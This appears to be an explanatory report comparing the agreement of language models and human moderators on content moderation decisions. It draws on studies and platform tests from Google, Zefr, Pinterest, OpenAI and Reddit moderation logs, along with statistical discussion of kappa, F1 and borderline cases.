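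The most doubtful assumption is that experts make mistakes independently. Let *c* be the increase in the probability that two experts both miss the verdict, compared with independent experts. If *p* stays the same, the probability that both match the verdict also rises by *c*, so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 2*c*. At *p* = 0.9, independent experts both miss on 1% of posts. If they both miss on 5%, they agree 90% of the time, as often as a perfect model agrees with either of them. If they always miss together, they agree on every post, including the 10% they get wrong.

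Reviewers can all make the same mistake, as in TSPA's example of an office that never properly received a training update. Reviewers there might agree very well with each other while misapplying the policy. A panel drawn from the same office would repeat the mistake in the reference label, so an audit would need a verdict from outside the office, perhaps from the people who wrote the policy.

Shared mistakes also mean that *p* is not a true upper limit. If experts' errors are independent, no model can predict an individual expert's label better than the panel's verdict does. But a model that has learned from moderators' past decisions can reproduce the mistakes they share and score above *p*. A looser limit holds whatever the pattern of errors. When two moderators disagree, any yes-or-no answer matches exactly one of them, so a model's average agreement with the pair cannot exceed (1 + *A*)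 / 2. Virpioja applies this to two moderators who agree on 80% of messages and gets a limit of 90%.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) scores a model by its rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined labels would be as informative as the model's output. One classifier, which predicted how many people would consider a news event "certainly accurate", had a published precision and recall of 50–75%. Its rater equivalence was 0.48, which means that asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest would have worked as well. Moderation studies rarely report a score like this, although it would be more useful to a platform deciding whether a model can replace a reviewer.

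### One crowd rater against the majority

Yue and Vance took their news comments from the Civil Comments archive, where most comments have labels from four crowd workers. For each comment, they picked one worker at random and compared that person's label with the majority label of the others. They compared each model's label with the majority label of all the workers.

| Labeller | Share flagged | Recall | Permitted comments flagged | Kappa |
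|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, limited to the crowd's flagging rate | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Detoxify, a classifier, at the crowd's flagging rate | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa classifier with Civil Comments labels in its training data | 8.3% | 76.2% | 2.7% | 0.71 |

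The single human did better than every language model in the main comparison, where the models' kappas ran from 0.10 to 0.33. Part of the gap comes from how much the models flagged. When free to use their own judgment, the two Claude models flagged about three or four times as many comments as the crowd's majority did. But when the researchers limited Sonnet to flagging at the crowd's rate, its kappa was still only 0.33. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the human's reference usually has one vote fewer, which makes it noisier. Missing context can't explain the gap either, since the raters and the models in the table all saw each comment on its own.

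The classifiers show that a program can match a majority better than one of its members does, as the derivation predicts. The 0.71 may be too high, because that classifier may have been trained on some of the same comments. Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia discussions instead and still reached 0.50.

Among the human raters, *p* also varied widely between labels. A single rater matched the majority on 93.5% of the comments the majority judged harmless but only 59.5% of those the majority judged toxic. If raters made errors independently, two of them would agree on about 88% of the harmless comments and 52% of the toxic ones.

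These results do not provide a benchmark for trained moderators. The crowd workers judged whether a comment was rude or hateful enough to make someone leave the discussion, and the models received the same definitions. Moderators with a detailed policy might agree more closely with each other, and the policy might also help a model.

### Is agreement the right standard for hard cases?

Even if researchers measured the limit precisely, Huang thinks they would be aiming at the wrong target. Huang, a legal scholar, criticises the whole practice of judging moderation models by their accuracy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

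1. Accuracy requires a right answer that people can identify or at least accept.
2. Content moderation has no objective source of right answers, so testers use the decisions of human moderators.
3. Moderators disagree, and some of their disagreements come from conflicts of values that cannot be resolved by consensus. Nobody can then say whose label is the right one.
4. A platform could impose a single standard anyway, but on a global service this would suppress reasonable disagreement between cultures.
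5. Platforms restrict people's speech without a constitution or an election behind them, so they need some other way to make their power legitimate.
6. In hard cases accuracy cannot do this. A platform has to give good reasons for its decision and follow a fair procedure in which users can take part.

Huang keeps accuracy as a goal for easy cases, along with speed and transparency. Huang would have language models pick out the hard cases, gather context on them for human reviewers, help explain the decisions and make it easier for users to take part.

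The studies above support the third premise well, but not all disagreement is a conflict of values. On Reddit, moderators who reverse a colleague's decision have served 51 days longer on average, according to *The Gray Area*, which suggests that some reversals correct beginners' mistakes. Huang also points to the US Supreme Court, where 26 of 43 free speech decisions over 20 years had dissents. The Court mostly chooses difficult cases, so this is weak evidence of how often ordinary cases divide people, but it does show that a court can decide with authority when its members disagree.

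The fourth premise seems weaker. Enforcing one rule unevenly does not respect different cultures, because the outcome depends on which moderator happens to open the case. A platform that wants to allow for local values can write different rules for different communities and apply each one consistently.

Huang's proposal also depends on agreement statistics, because someone has to sort the hard cases from the easy ones, and the most obvious sign of a hard case is that competent moderators disagree about it. If a model treated every divisive post as easy, users would not get the reasons and procedures that Huang wants for them.

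### Disagreement as error or as information

Ordinary quality control treats a moderator who departs from the reference label as mistaken. Vecchi and colleagues are among the researchers, often called perspectivists, who prefer to keep every label and record who gave it. On this view, recording a comment as a "violation" whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0 discards information about the comment. Vecchi and colleagues found that labellers' attitudes, experience of online discussion and views on AI affected how readily they called for moderation.

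*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of 863 registered users of AOL's comment sections with those of professional moderators on the same ten comments. Users matched the professionals on 54% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.09. In about 35% of their explanations for keeping a comment, users accepted that it was toxic but said it was not bad enough to remove. These users may have read the comment as the moderator did but set a higher bar for removal. Only one professional had ruled on each comment, so another might have sided with the users. Barnoy warns against treating professionals as a neutral gold standard.

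Disagreement between moderators sometimes points to a problem with the policy. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023), a Google paper, shows this with synthetic data in which three reviewers answer questions about products. Kappa is 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another, which suggests a problem with the second question. An auditor who looked only at the overall kappa of 0.48 would miss it. Virpioja suggests using disagreements between moderators and a model to find unclear rules, much as OpenAI does in its policy-revision loop.

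Whether a disagreement is an error depends on its cause. If a moderator overlooked a sentence in the policy, the label is wrong and not worth preserving. If two moderators understand the policy and the comment in the same way but set different thresholds for a violation, the policy doesn't settle the question. A single agreement rate counts both cases as failures.

### Consistency and the need for a final decision

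*Venire* accepts that moderators will disagree and that a team benefits from diverse views. But it points out that communities lack the time for joint decisions, so one moderator usually decides alone, and members become frustrated when similar comments are treated differently. Yang and colleagues add that inconsistent reviews can create legal risks for a company.

Wykop.pl deals with this by having five moderators assess each reported item independently and taking a majority vote. Appeals go to moderators who had no part in the first decision. The earlier formula suggests that when *p* = 0.9, two moderators working alone agree 82% of the time, while two separate panels of five would agree 98% of the time. When *p* = 0.6, panels raise agreement only from 52% to 57%. Panels remove most of the inconsistency that comes from occasional slips, but on the hardest cases a second panel would often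 disagree with the first. This supports Huang's doubts about accuracy in such cases and strengthens the argument for a body whose decision is final.

A model is a cheaper way to get consistent decisions. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, only 2.4% of its decisions changed, and the two runs had a kappa of 0.93. But Haiku was also consistently harsh towards comments containing "you", and consistency does little for users if the same mistake affects them every time.

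A final authority, such as a head moderator or the Oversight Board, can end a dispute that panels would keep reopening, even if its ruling is not the only reasonable one. But its rulings make moderation consistent only if moderators and models apply them to later cases. Otherwise, someone whose comment is removed can fairly ask why a similar comment stayed up last month.

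## What platforms and researchers have measured overall

A model can apply a policy consistently and still disagree with the moderators trained on it. Platforms and researchers have compared the two in two ways. Some treat the moderators' decisions as correct and count how often the model matches them. A model cannot outscore the moderators this way, because any disagreement counts as its error. Others have policy experts decide the correct labels, then score both models and ordinary moderators against those labels. Pinterest's 2026 tests are the best evidence of this second kind on recent models. The strongest model did about as well as one trained reviewer. Models from 2024 and earlier generally did worse.

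### Matching the decisions of Google's raters

Thomas and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 against the decisions of the company's moderators, whom it calls raters, on 50,000 English comments. For each of four policies (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation), the raters had found 10,000 comments in violation. The other 10,000 comments broke none of Google's policies. Half the comments had 11 words or fewer. The prompts contained a numbered version of Google's public policies. PaLM 2 predates Google's Gemini models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but few other platforms have described a test in this much detail.

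For each policy, the researchers mixed the 10,000 violating comments with the 10,000 permitted ones. The larger model did best overall when its prompt also included a few similar comments that raters had already decided:

| Policy | Recall | Specificity | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election misinformation | 97.4% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| Hate speech | 94.8% | 87.3% | 91.1% | 0.82 |
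| Violent extremism | 89.7% | 92.5% | 91.1% | 0.82 |
| Harassment | 96.4% | 83.9% | 90.1% | 0.80 |

The kappas follow from the even split between violating and permitted comments. The model and the raters disagreed on 7.4% of all 80,000 decisions. They agreed equally often on hate speech and violent extremism, but the model's errors leaned in opposite directions. On hate speech, it missed 5% of the violations and flagged 13% of the permitted comments. On extremism, it missed 10% and flagged under 8%.

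Agreement also depended on how many policies the model had to read at once. When the researchers put all four policies into one prompt, without examples, the larger model's agreement on election misinformation, the last policy in the prompt, fell from 98.3% to 84.6%. Agreement on the other three fell by 2 to 9 points. A large platform has many more than four policies, so testing one policy at a time may overstate how often a model would agree with moderators when it has to apply all of them together.

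The raters' labels seem to have been more reliable for violations than for permitted comments. When the researchers checked 500 labels, they agreed with 90–98% of the violation labels, depending on the policy, but with only 77% of the labels on permitted comments. They disputed 8% of the labels on permitted comments and lacked the context to judge the other 15%.

This could explain some of the model's apparent mistakes. Under the harassment policy, it flagged 16% of the permitted comments. Even if all of the disputed 8% were harassment that the raters had missed and the model had caught, that would account for only half of the 16%. Missing context might account for some of the rest.

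### Scoring models and moderators side by side

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 trailed experienced moderators in every area tested, though often by a small margin. It also reports that GPT-4 performed as well as moderators with only light training, while SiliconANGLE (2023) and VentureBeat report that GPT-4 outperformed them.

The text of OpenAI's post omits the number of cases, the policies, the share of violations, the source of the reference labels and the amount of training that counted as light. Without the number of cases, readers cannot tell whether a small lead over the lightly trained group was due to chance. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI had already used the same cases to refine the policy. The ranking is plausible, but it cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-4 agreed with human moderators.

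Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) published much more about their test in *AI vs. Human Moderators*. They work for Zefr, a brand-safety company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to content they dislike. They gave six models 1,500 videos in about a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and asked whether each belonged to a particular risk category: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; or children's content. Professional reviewers had put 823 of the videos, or 55%, in the category being tested. Both the reviewers and the models considered only the first 60 seconds. A video can belong to one of these categories without breaking any platform rule, so the test is only a rough guide to removal decisions.

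| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of labelling the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

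With this mix of videos, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.71. The ranking of the models also partly depends on the choice of F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a higher F1 than GPT-4o, 0.91 to 0.87, but their precision and recall imply similar kappas of about 0.76 and 0.75. Gemini found more of the risky videos but wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe ones, compared with about 7% for GPT-4o.

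Some of the false flags may come from the way Zefr turned its policy into prompts. The models answered a series of yes-or-no questions for each category, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category. If a model has a 3% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of five questions, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 14% of safe videos.

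The human F1 of 0.98 is probably too high. The models were scored against the reviewers' labels, but the reviewers were scored by a senior colleague who checked a sample of their finished work. Someone checking an existing label is likely to agree with more doubtful decisions than someone who labels the video from scratch. The senior colleague did correct some labels, including one from a reviewer who had passed a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models had put in the death and injury category. But all six models also wrongly placed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, and none recognised a story told by someone in a furry animal costume as children's content.

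The costs are easier to interpret than the accuracy gap. The most expensive model cost less than half as much as the human reviewers, and the cheapest cost about a fortieth as much. These figures exclude the cost of writing prompts and checking the results. Levi and colleagues favour combining models with human review. This suits a company that sells brand-safety services, but their figures also show that the human reviewers were much more accurate.

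### Recent models at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has published two comparisons in which subject experts decided the reference labels. The human baseline is a single decision by a trained professional reviewer who is not one of these experts. Pinterest keeps the absolute scores confidential and reports only each labeller's difference from that baseline, in percentage points.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) includes the newer models and covers two unnamed policy areas, A and B. The table uses the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted items that a labeller flags, so a negative number in that column is an improvement.

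| Labeller | Recall, A | False positive rate, A | F1, A | Recall, B | False positive rate, B | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, complete policy | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 | – | – | – |
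| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Dobi and colleagues describe the best individual models as modestly behind the single reviewer, but in their figures Gemini 3.1 Pro has a slightly higher F1 than the reviewer in both areas. In area B, its F1 is close to that of the majority vote of three reviewers. Gemini achieves these scores by flagging more content, including more that is permitted. Pinterest does not give the size of the golden sets, so a lead of 0.2 points could easily be noise.

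In area A, GPT-5.4 was 3.8 points behind the reviewer when given a shortened policy and 0.2 points ahead when given the complete document, although its reasoning setting may also have changed. A model that does badly with a shortened policy may therefore lack the rules it needs rather than misread the ones it was given.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, tested somewhat older models on adult content. The published differences imply that roughly 57% of the items in its golden set were violations. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models perform about as well as one non-expert reviewer but worse than the experts. That conclusion depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5's F1 was 6.8 points below the non-expert reviewer's with a prompt designed to reduce false positives, and 3.1 points above it with a more balanced prompt.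 Recall differed by 24 points between the two prompts, a larger gap than between most of the models.

A model and a human reviewer can also have similar F1 scores but flag very different content. GPT-4.1 was within 0.5 points of the reviewer on F1 and 3.2 on accuracy, and Dobi and colleagues cite differences of this size as evidence that Pinterest's labelling model performs about as well as people. But GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 20 points more of the permitted content than the reviewer did, which would matter to users whose images were taken down. Its F1 stayed close to the reviewer's because it also caught 9 points more of the violations.

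One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall 22.6 points higher than the human reviewer's. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of the adult content in the set. Tian and colleagues deliberately include many rare items and edge cases in their golden sets, so the same person would probably miss less in an ordinary queue.

The design may favour the models, because Pinterest's engineers can refine a prompt against the golden set until it reaches a target, while the reviewers had no similar chance to practise on it.

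Pinterest uses the resulting labels only to estimate what share of views goes to violating content. Dobi and colleagues explain that even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate this estimate. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everything else, the estimate is about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

### Matching the golden set on every policy at once

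OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the lowest scores from any major company. Its test counted a text as correct only if the model matched the golden set under every policy at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and its internal moderation model, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%.

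A score of 46.3% does not mean that the model gets most moderation decisions wrong. Suppose it has probability *r* of being right under each of *k* policies, and its errors are independent. The probability that it is right under all of them is

*r*^*k*

A model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would pass the test on 47% of texts. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to get a similar score. A human moderator who was right 95% of the time on each of five policies would pass on only 77% of texts.

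Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing text can lead to errors under several policies. OpenAI also does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single one. If there were five, a score of 46.3% could mean an average accuracy per policy anywhere from 46%, if the model misjudged each failed text under all five policies, to 89%, if it misjudged each under only one.

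The strict measure suits a service that enforces many rules, since one wrongly flagged violation can be enough to remove a harmless post. It is much less useful for judging agreement with people, because OpenAI published no human score on the same test. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9%. The gap between that and the 46.3% on the strict measure is due to the different texts and scoring rules as well as the difficulty of applying several policies at once.

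### What happens in live queues

Thomas and colleagues also tried their larger model on a live queue of English-language user reports at Google. About 90% of these reports were mistaken. For 30 days the model labelled a random sample of 2,700 items in "shadow mode", so its answers had no effect on the content. The researchers compared its labels with the final human verdict, which sometimes involved more than one rater.

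The researchers estimated that the model could remove 41.5% of the items from the raters' queue while passing on 95.1% of the violations. If exactly 10% of the sample broke the rules, the raters would have had about 1,580 of the 2,700 items left to review, and the model would have wrongly cleared about 13 of the 270 violations.

The model cleared far less of the harmless material in the live queue than in the balanced tests. At a similar recall, it cleared 85–99% of the permitted comments in those tests, depending on the policy, while the figures above imply that it cleared about 46% in the live queue. There, a single prompt had to cover more than 20 policies, and the researchers had simplified the rules so that the model would err on the side of flagging and the raters would catch the false positives. For example, a rule against dehumanising people because of their race might become a rule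 against discussing anyone's race at all.

This model would do poorly as a moderator, agreeing with the raters on only about half of the items, with a kappa of about 0.13. It could still save them a lot of work as a filter. A low agreement rate is therefore not always a reason to reject a model, and a platform has to decide what the model is for before choosing a statistic.

In a separate pilot, Google highlighted for its raters the words that the model identified as most relevant to its verdict. The raters' precision rose by 11 points and their recall by 9 compared with the previous two weeks. The raters had volunteered for the feature, and no comparison group worked without it during the same period, so some of the gain might have come from changes in the content or in the raters' habits.

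A much smaller comparison from a working system was less encouraging. The AI-assisted system reached the same decision as professional moderators on six of the ten AOL comments that Barnoy studied. It leaned towards publishing seven of the ten, while the professionals published five, which gives a kappa of 0.2. They agreed on all four comments categorised as violence or personal attacks, but on neither of the two hate speech comments.

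Ten comments are far too few to estimate an agreement rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for six out of ten would run from about 26% to 88%, and these comments were hand-picked as typical examples of their categories. Barnoy also did not test a language model working from a written policy. The system, made by the comment-hosting company OpenWeb, combines several signals and outside tools. It sent the comments it published to a professional for checking, so its decisions to publish were closer to provisional than final. Users agreed with the system on 65% of decisions, more often than with the professionals, but their kappa with the system was still only 0.19.

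### Company claims without base rates

Meta says its AI systems now outperform human reviewers. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, the company reported 13% fewer enforcement mistakes and 10% more violations found. The Decoder reports that Meta has seen these results in tests since March 2026.

Both figures are relative, and Meta has not published the starting points. A 13% reduction in mistaken removals could mean a drop from the reviewers' 10 in every 100 removals to 8.7, or from 30 to about 26. Finding 10% more violations could mean a rise in recall from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to 99%. The claim implies that Meta judged mistakes against something other than the ordinary reviewers' decisions. Meta compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but it has not said whether it used their decisions as the reference for these percentages.

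Meta also reports that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It does not say whether the AI and the people examined the same posts. If they did, the people must have missed more than half of the violations. If the AI examined more posts, the result mostly reflects its capacity rather than its judgment. Employees have complained to the press that the new systems remove harmless posts, but a few complaints cannot establish an error rate either.

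Roblox (2025), a gaming platform, says it deploys AI only where the AI's precision and recall are significantly higher than those of humans, but it gives no figures. It also sends the same examples to several moderators, and if their labels agree less than 80% of the time, it reconsiders the policy or the training. If the 80% refers to agreement between pairs of moderators on yes-or-no labels, the 90% limit that Virpioja calculated for a model would apply at that threshold.

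### Which figures can be compared

The table leaves out Meta and Roblox because their claims don't include the numbers needed for a comparison. F1 differences are in percentage points and cover only individual models.

| Test | Reference label | Human score on the same test | Share of violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Not stated | Yes, two groups | Not stated | Below experienced moderators |
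| Thomas and colleagues, PaLM 2 | Rater's decision | No | 50% | 90–98% agreement |
| Google's live pilot, PaLM 2 | Final human verdict | No | About 10% | 95% recall with 41.5% of the queue removed |
| Levi and colleagues, six models | Professional reviewer's label | Yes, by a different method | 55% | F1 of 0.86–0.91 |
| Tian and colleagues, older models | Expert golden set | Yes | About 57% | F1 from −6.8 to +3.1 against one reviewer |
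| Dobi and colleagues, newer models | Expert golden set | Yes | Not stated | F1 from −8.8 to +2.4 against one reviewer |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Golden set, all policies at once | No | Not stated | 43.6–46.3% |
| Barnoy, OpenWeb's system | Professional's decision | Users only | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 agreed |

The safest comparisons are between labellers within one of Pinterest's golden sets, because all of them were scored on the same items against the same expert labels. Readers can compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 in area A, or either model with the single reviewer, if they allow for the unknown sample size and the tuned prompts. Gemini's scores of +0.2 in area A and +2.4 in area B don't show that it is better at applying policy B, because the reviewer who sets the zero point may have done worse in area B.

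Google's scores for its four policies are comparable with each other, since the test sets all had the same balance and shared the same permitted comments. Comparing them with Zefr's results is riskier because the tasks differed. PaLM 2 labelled short English comments, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to interpret videos in many languages. Both companies used roughly balanced sets, so the share of violations does little to distort a comparison of kappas. But PaLM 2's higher kappas, 0.80 or above against about 0.75 for the two newer models, don't show that it is the better moderator. Google's 91% agreement and Zefr's F1 of 0.91 aren't directly comparable either, because they are different metrics.

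OpenAI's 46.3% is comparable only with other scores on the same multi-policy test. Google's 41.5% is a reduction in workload, so it cannot be ranked as a measure of accuracy.

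## How agreement changes on borderline cases

Few platforms publish separate agreement figures for borderline cases, so most of the evidence comes from researchers. In the largest study, which used Reddit comments, the best of six language models predicted the final decision only slightly better than chance when human moderators had disagreed. The same models did about as badly on undisputed decisions by bots, but better when a human had overruled a bot. Disagreement between moderators therefore does not reliably predict where models will do badly, which depends largely on why a case is difficult.

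### Why a case can be hard

One of the disputed comments in *The Gray Area*, which moderators eventually removed, reads "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Nothing in the sentence suggests a violation, so the reason for removing it was probably in the conversation or the account's history. Images raise the same problem of missing context. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a policy may restrict a graphic picture posted to shock people but treat it differently in a news report or a medical explanation.

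Moderators can disagree about how to apply a vaguely worded policy even when they have the full context. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, discuss a user's message to a chatbot, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The message expresses a wish to do harm but contains no instructions. A rule against "promoting violence" might cover expressing such a wish, giving instructions, or both, so two careful moderators could interpret it differently.

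Moderators can also agree on what a post means but weigh its consequences differently. If someone writes about suicidal thoughts, leaving the post up may bring them help, while removing it may protect other readers. Suicide accounted for about 1.5% of the disputed Reddit cases and almost none of the undisputed ones.

Other disputes are over easy cases. AutoModerator, a program that Reddit moderators use to filter comments, removed a remark that people were "already too entrenched in education". The forum banned transgender topics, and its filter matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". A moderator who restores that comment is correcting a labelling error.

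Here, a case is borderline if competent people applying the same policy might disagree about it. Only missing context, vague wording and conflicting values can make a case borderline in this sense. Studies rarely separate these causes from each other or from simple mistakes.

### How researchers find borderline cases

*The Gray Area* counts a comment as disputed if two or more moderators took opposite actions on it. A strength of this measure is that it uses real decisions that had consequences. But it can include reversals that only corrected a slip. It also misses hard cases that only one moderator handled, and may miss cases where a second moderator disagreed but left the first decision in place.

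Raters in a research study usually decide independently, which avoids the problem of deference. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gave each text to three crowd workers and checked whether all three agreed. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used disagreement among annotators to separate easy questions from hard ones.

Some disagreements still come from rater mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are true toss-ups and that each rater makes a mistake on 3% of the other 900. Two raters will disagree on about 50 of the toss-ups and 52 of the clear posts. About half of the disputed posts are then clear, and half of the toss-ups are missed because the raters happen to agree on them. With three raters, about 75 toss-ups produce a split, but so do about 79 clear posts.

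Researchers can also write borderline content, so that they know which rule each text is meant to test. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the help of language models. But a violation that seems subtle to its writer may be obvious to a moderator, and invented text is unlikely to reproduce the feuds and in-jokes of a real forum. Majumdar and colleagues used a more natural alternative, Bluesky posts that resemble ones already moderated.

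The easiest test for borderline cases is whether models disagree. Lu and colleagues asked two models to label each case twice and sent it to human experts unless all four labels matched. This method flags texts that confuse models but not people. It also misses cases where the models make the same mistake, so the researchers audited a random sample of 300 unanimous cases.

| Test for "borderline" | Also lets in | Leaves out | Human labellers |
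|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators reversed each other | Corrected slips | Hard cases that one moderator handled alone | Volunteer moderators |
| Raters split | Careless or poorly informed answers | Cases where raters share a mistake | Crowd workers or other annotators |
| Content written near the policy line | Texts that only the writer finds subtle | Difficulties that nobody thought to write | Crowd workers |
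| Models disagreed | Texts that confuse only models | Mistakes that models share | Trained annotation experts |

Only *The Gray Area* uses the decisions of working moderators, and those moderators are volunteers. Lu and colleagues chose annotators familiar with policy interpretation, content review or safety evaluation and trained them for the task. They do not describe these annotators as platform moderators. Zhang and colleagues used people with research backgrounds in language processing. None of these studies measures agreement with professional moderators trained on a platform's policy.

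### Disputes among Reddit moderators

*The Gray Area* uses moderation logs published by 24 forums, most of which cover politics or other controversial subjects. Over five years, 783 human moderators and 67 bots took 4.3 million actions on about 3.7 million pieces of content. The dataset ends at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 because language models might have changed moderators' behaviour after that.

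Disputed cases account for 13.54% of these actions, which the researchers round to one case in seven. But a disputed comment has at least two actions, so if the percentage is a share of actions, as the paper states, fewer than 8% of the comments were disputed.

It is also unclear how many disputes were humans correcting bots. The paper reports that 54% of disputed cases involved only humans, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, and under 8% began and ended with humans. Those figures cannot describe the same set of cases. Still, humans clearly overruled bots often. In 93% of the disputes that went from a bot to a human, the bot had removed the comment and a human approved it immediately afterwards. One racism filter removed a comment about body fat because its writer joked about being a "europoor".

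Across 11,587 pairs of opposing actions, moderators who reversed a colleague had an average of 51 more days of experience than that colleague (95% confidence interval: 37 to 65 days). The researchers conclude that experts correct less experienced colleagues. That may be true in some cases, but 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose start dates go back as far as 2012. Senior moderators may also feel freer to overrule people, so the pattern does not establish that the later decision was better.

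Moderators cited trolling in almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which users of one forum descend on another to disrupt it, was also more common among disputed cases. To identify either one, a moderator has to guess what the user was trying to do. Rules about format, such as a minimum comment length, caused few disputes.

To test language models, the researchers drew 1,000 cases from each forum, 24,000 in all. Half were disputed and half were not, with equal numbers of removals and approvals in each half. A model received the forum's name, description and rules, along with the comment but not the surrounding conversation, and chose whether to approve or remove it. The reference label was the last action in the log. The scores below are macro-F1:

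| Model | Human decision, undisputed | Humans disagreed | Human overruled a bot | Bot decision, undisputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on an even mix of removals and approvals. Every model scored 0.06 to 0.21 lower on decisions that humans disputed than on undisputed ones. But even the undisputed decisions were hard to predict, and a likely reason is that the surrounding conversations were missing. Almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and a harmless remark can be removed along with the argument around it.

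Macro-F1 depends on the mix of labels, which may also explain part of the difference between the columns. Bots mostly remove comments, so the four groups probably contain different mixes of removals and approvals, even though the researchers balanced the disputed and undisputed halves. A model that is right about 60% of removals and 60% of approvals scores 0.60 on an even mix but only 0.48 if nine in ten of the decisions are removals. Llama 70B's drop from 0.61 to 0.51 is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it appears.

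### What the comment itself reveals

The researchers also measured difficulty one comment at a time, which makes the mix less of a problem. They used pointwise V-information, or PVI, a statistic from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). It compares the probability that a model gives the correct label after reading the text with the probability of that label when the model has no text to go on:

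PVI = log₂ p(*y* | *x*) − log₂ p(*y*)

Here *x* is the comment, *y* is the final decision, and V stands for the family of models used to make the prediction. Half of the decisions in the sample were removals, so p(*y*) is about 0.5 and its base-2 logarithm is about −1. PVI is 1 if the model is certain of the correct decision, 0 if the comment doesn't change the model's prediction, and negative if the comment lowers the probability the model gives the correct decision.

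To obtain the probabilities, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model released in 2019, on 80% of the cases and had it predict the other 20%. They did this five times, with a different 20% held out each time, so RoBERTa predicted every case without having trained on it. It gave removal a probability of about 94% for one disputed comment that was full of slurs and demanded a ban, so that comment's PVI was 0.906. For the comment about the "good experiment", the probability was only 7% and the PVI was −2.887.

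Disputes among humans and undisputed bot decisions both had a lower PVI than undisputed human decisions at almost every percentile. Cases where a human overruled a bot had a higher PVI. This fits the filter's mistake about "entrenched", where the comment is plainly harmless, so a model can predict that someone will restore it.

Bot decisions that nobody disputed may be hard to predict because they rest on information outside the comment, such as the age of the account. They may also be mistakes that nobody corrected. AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" from political forums, where moderators rarely challenged removals of this kind. A model that would keep such a comment loses points for disagreeing with the bot.

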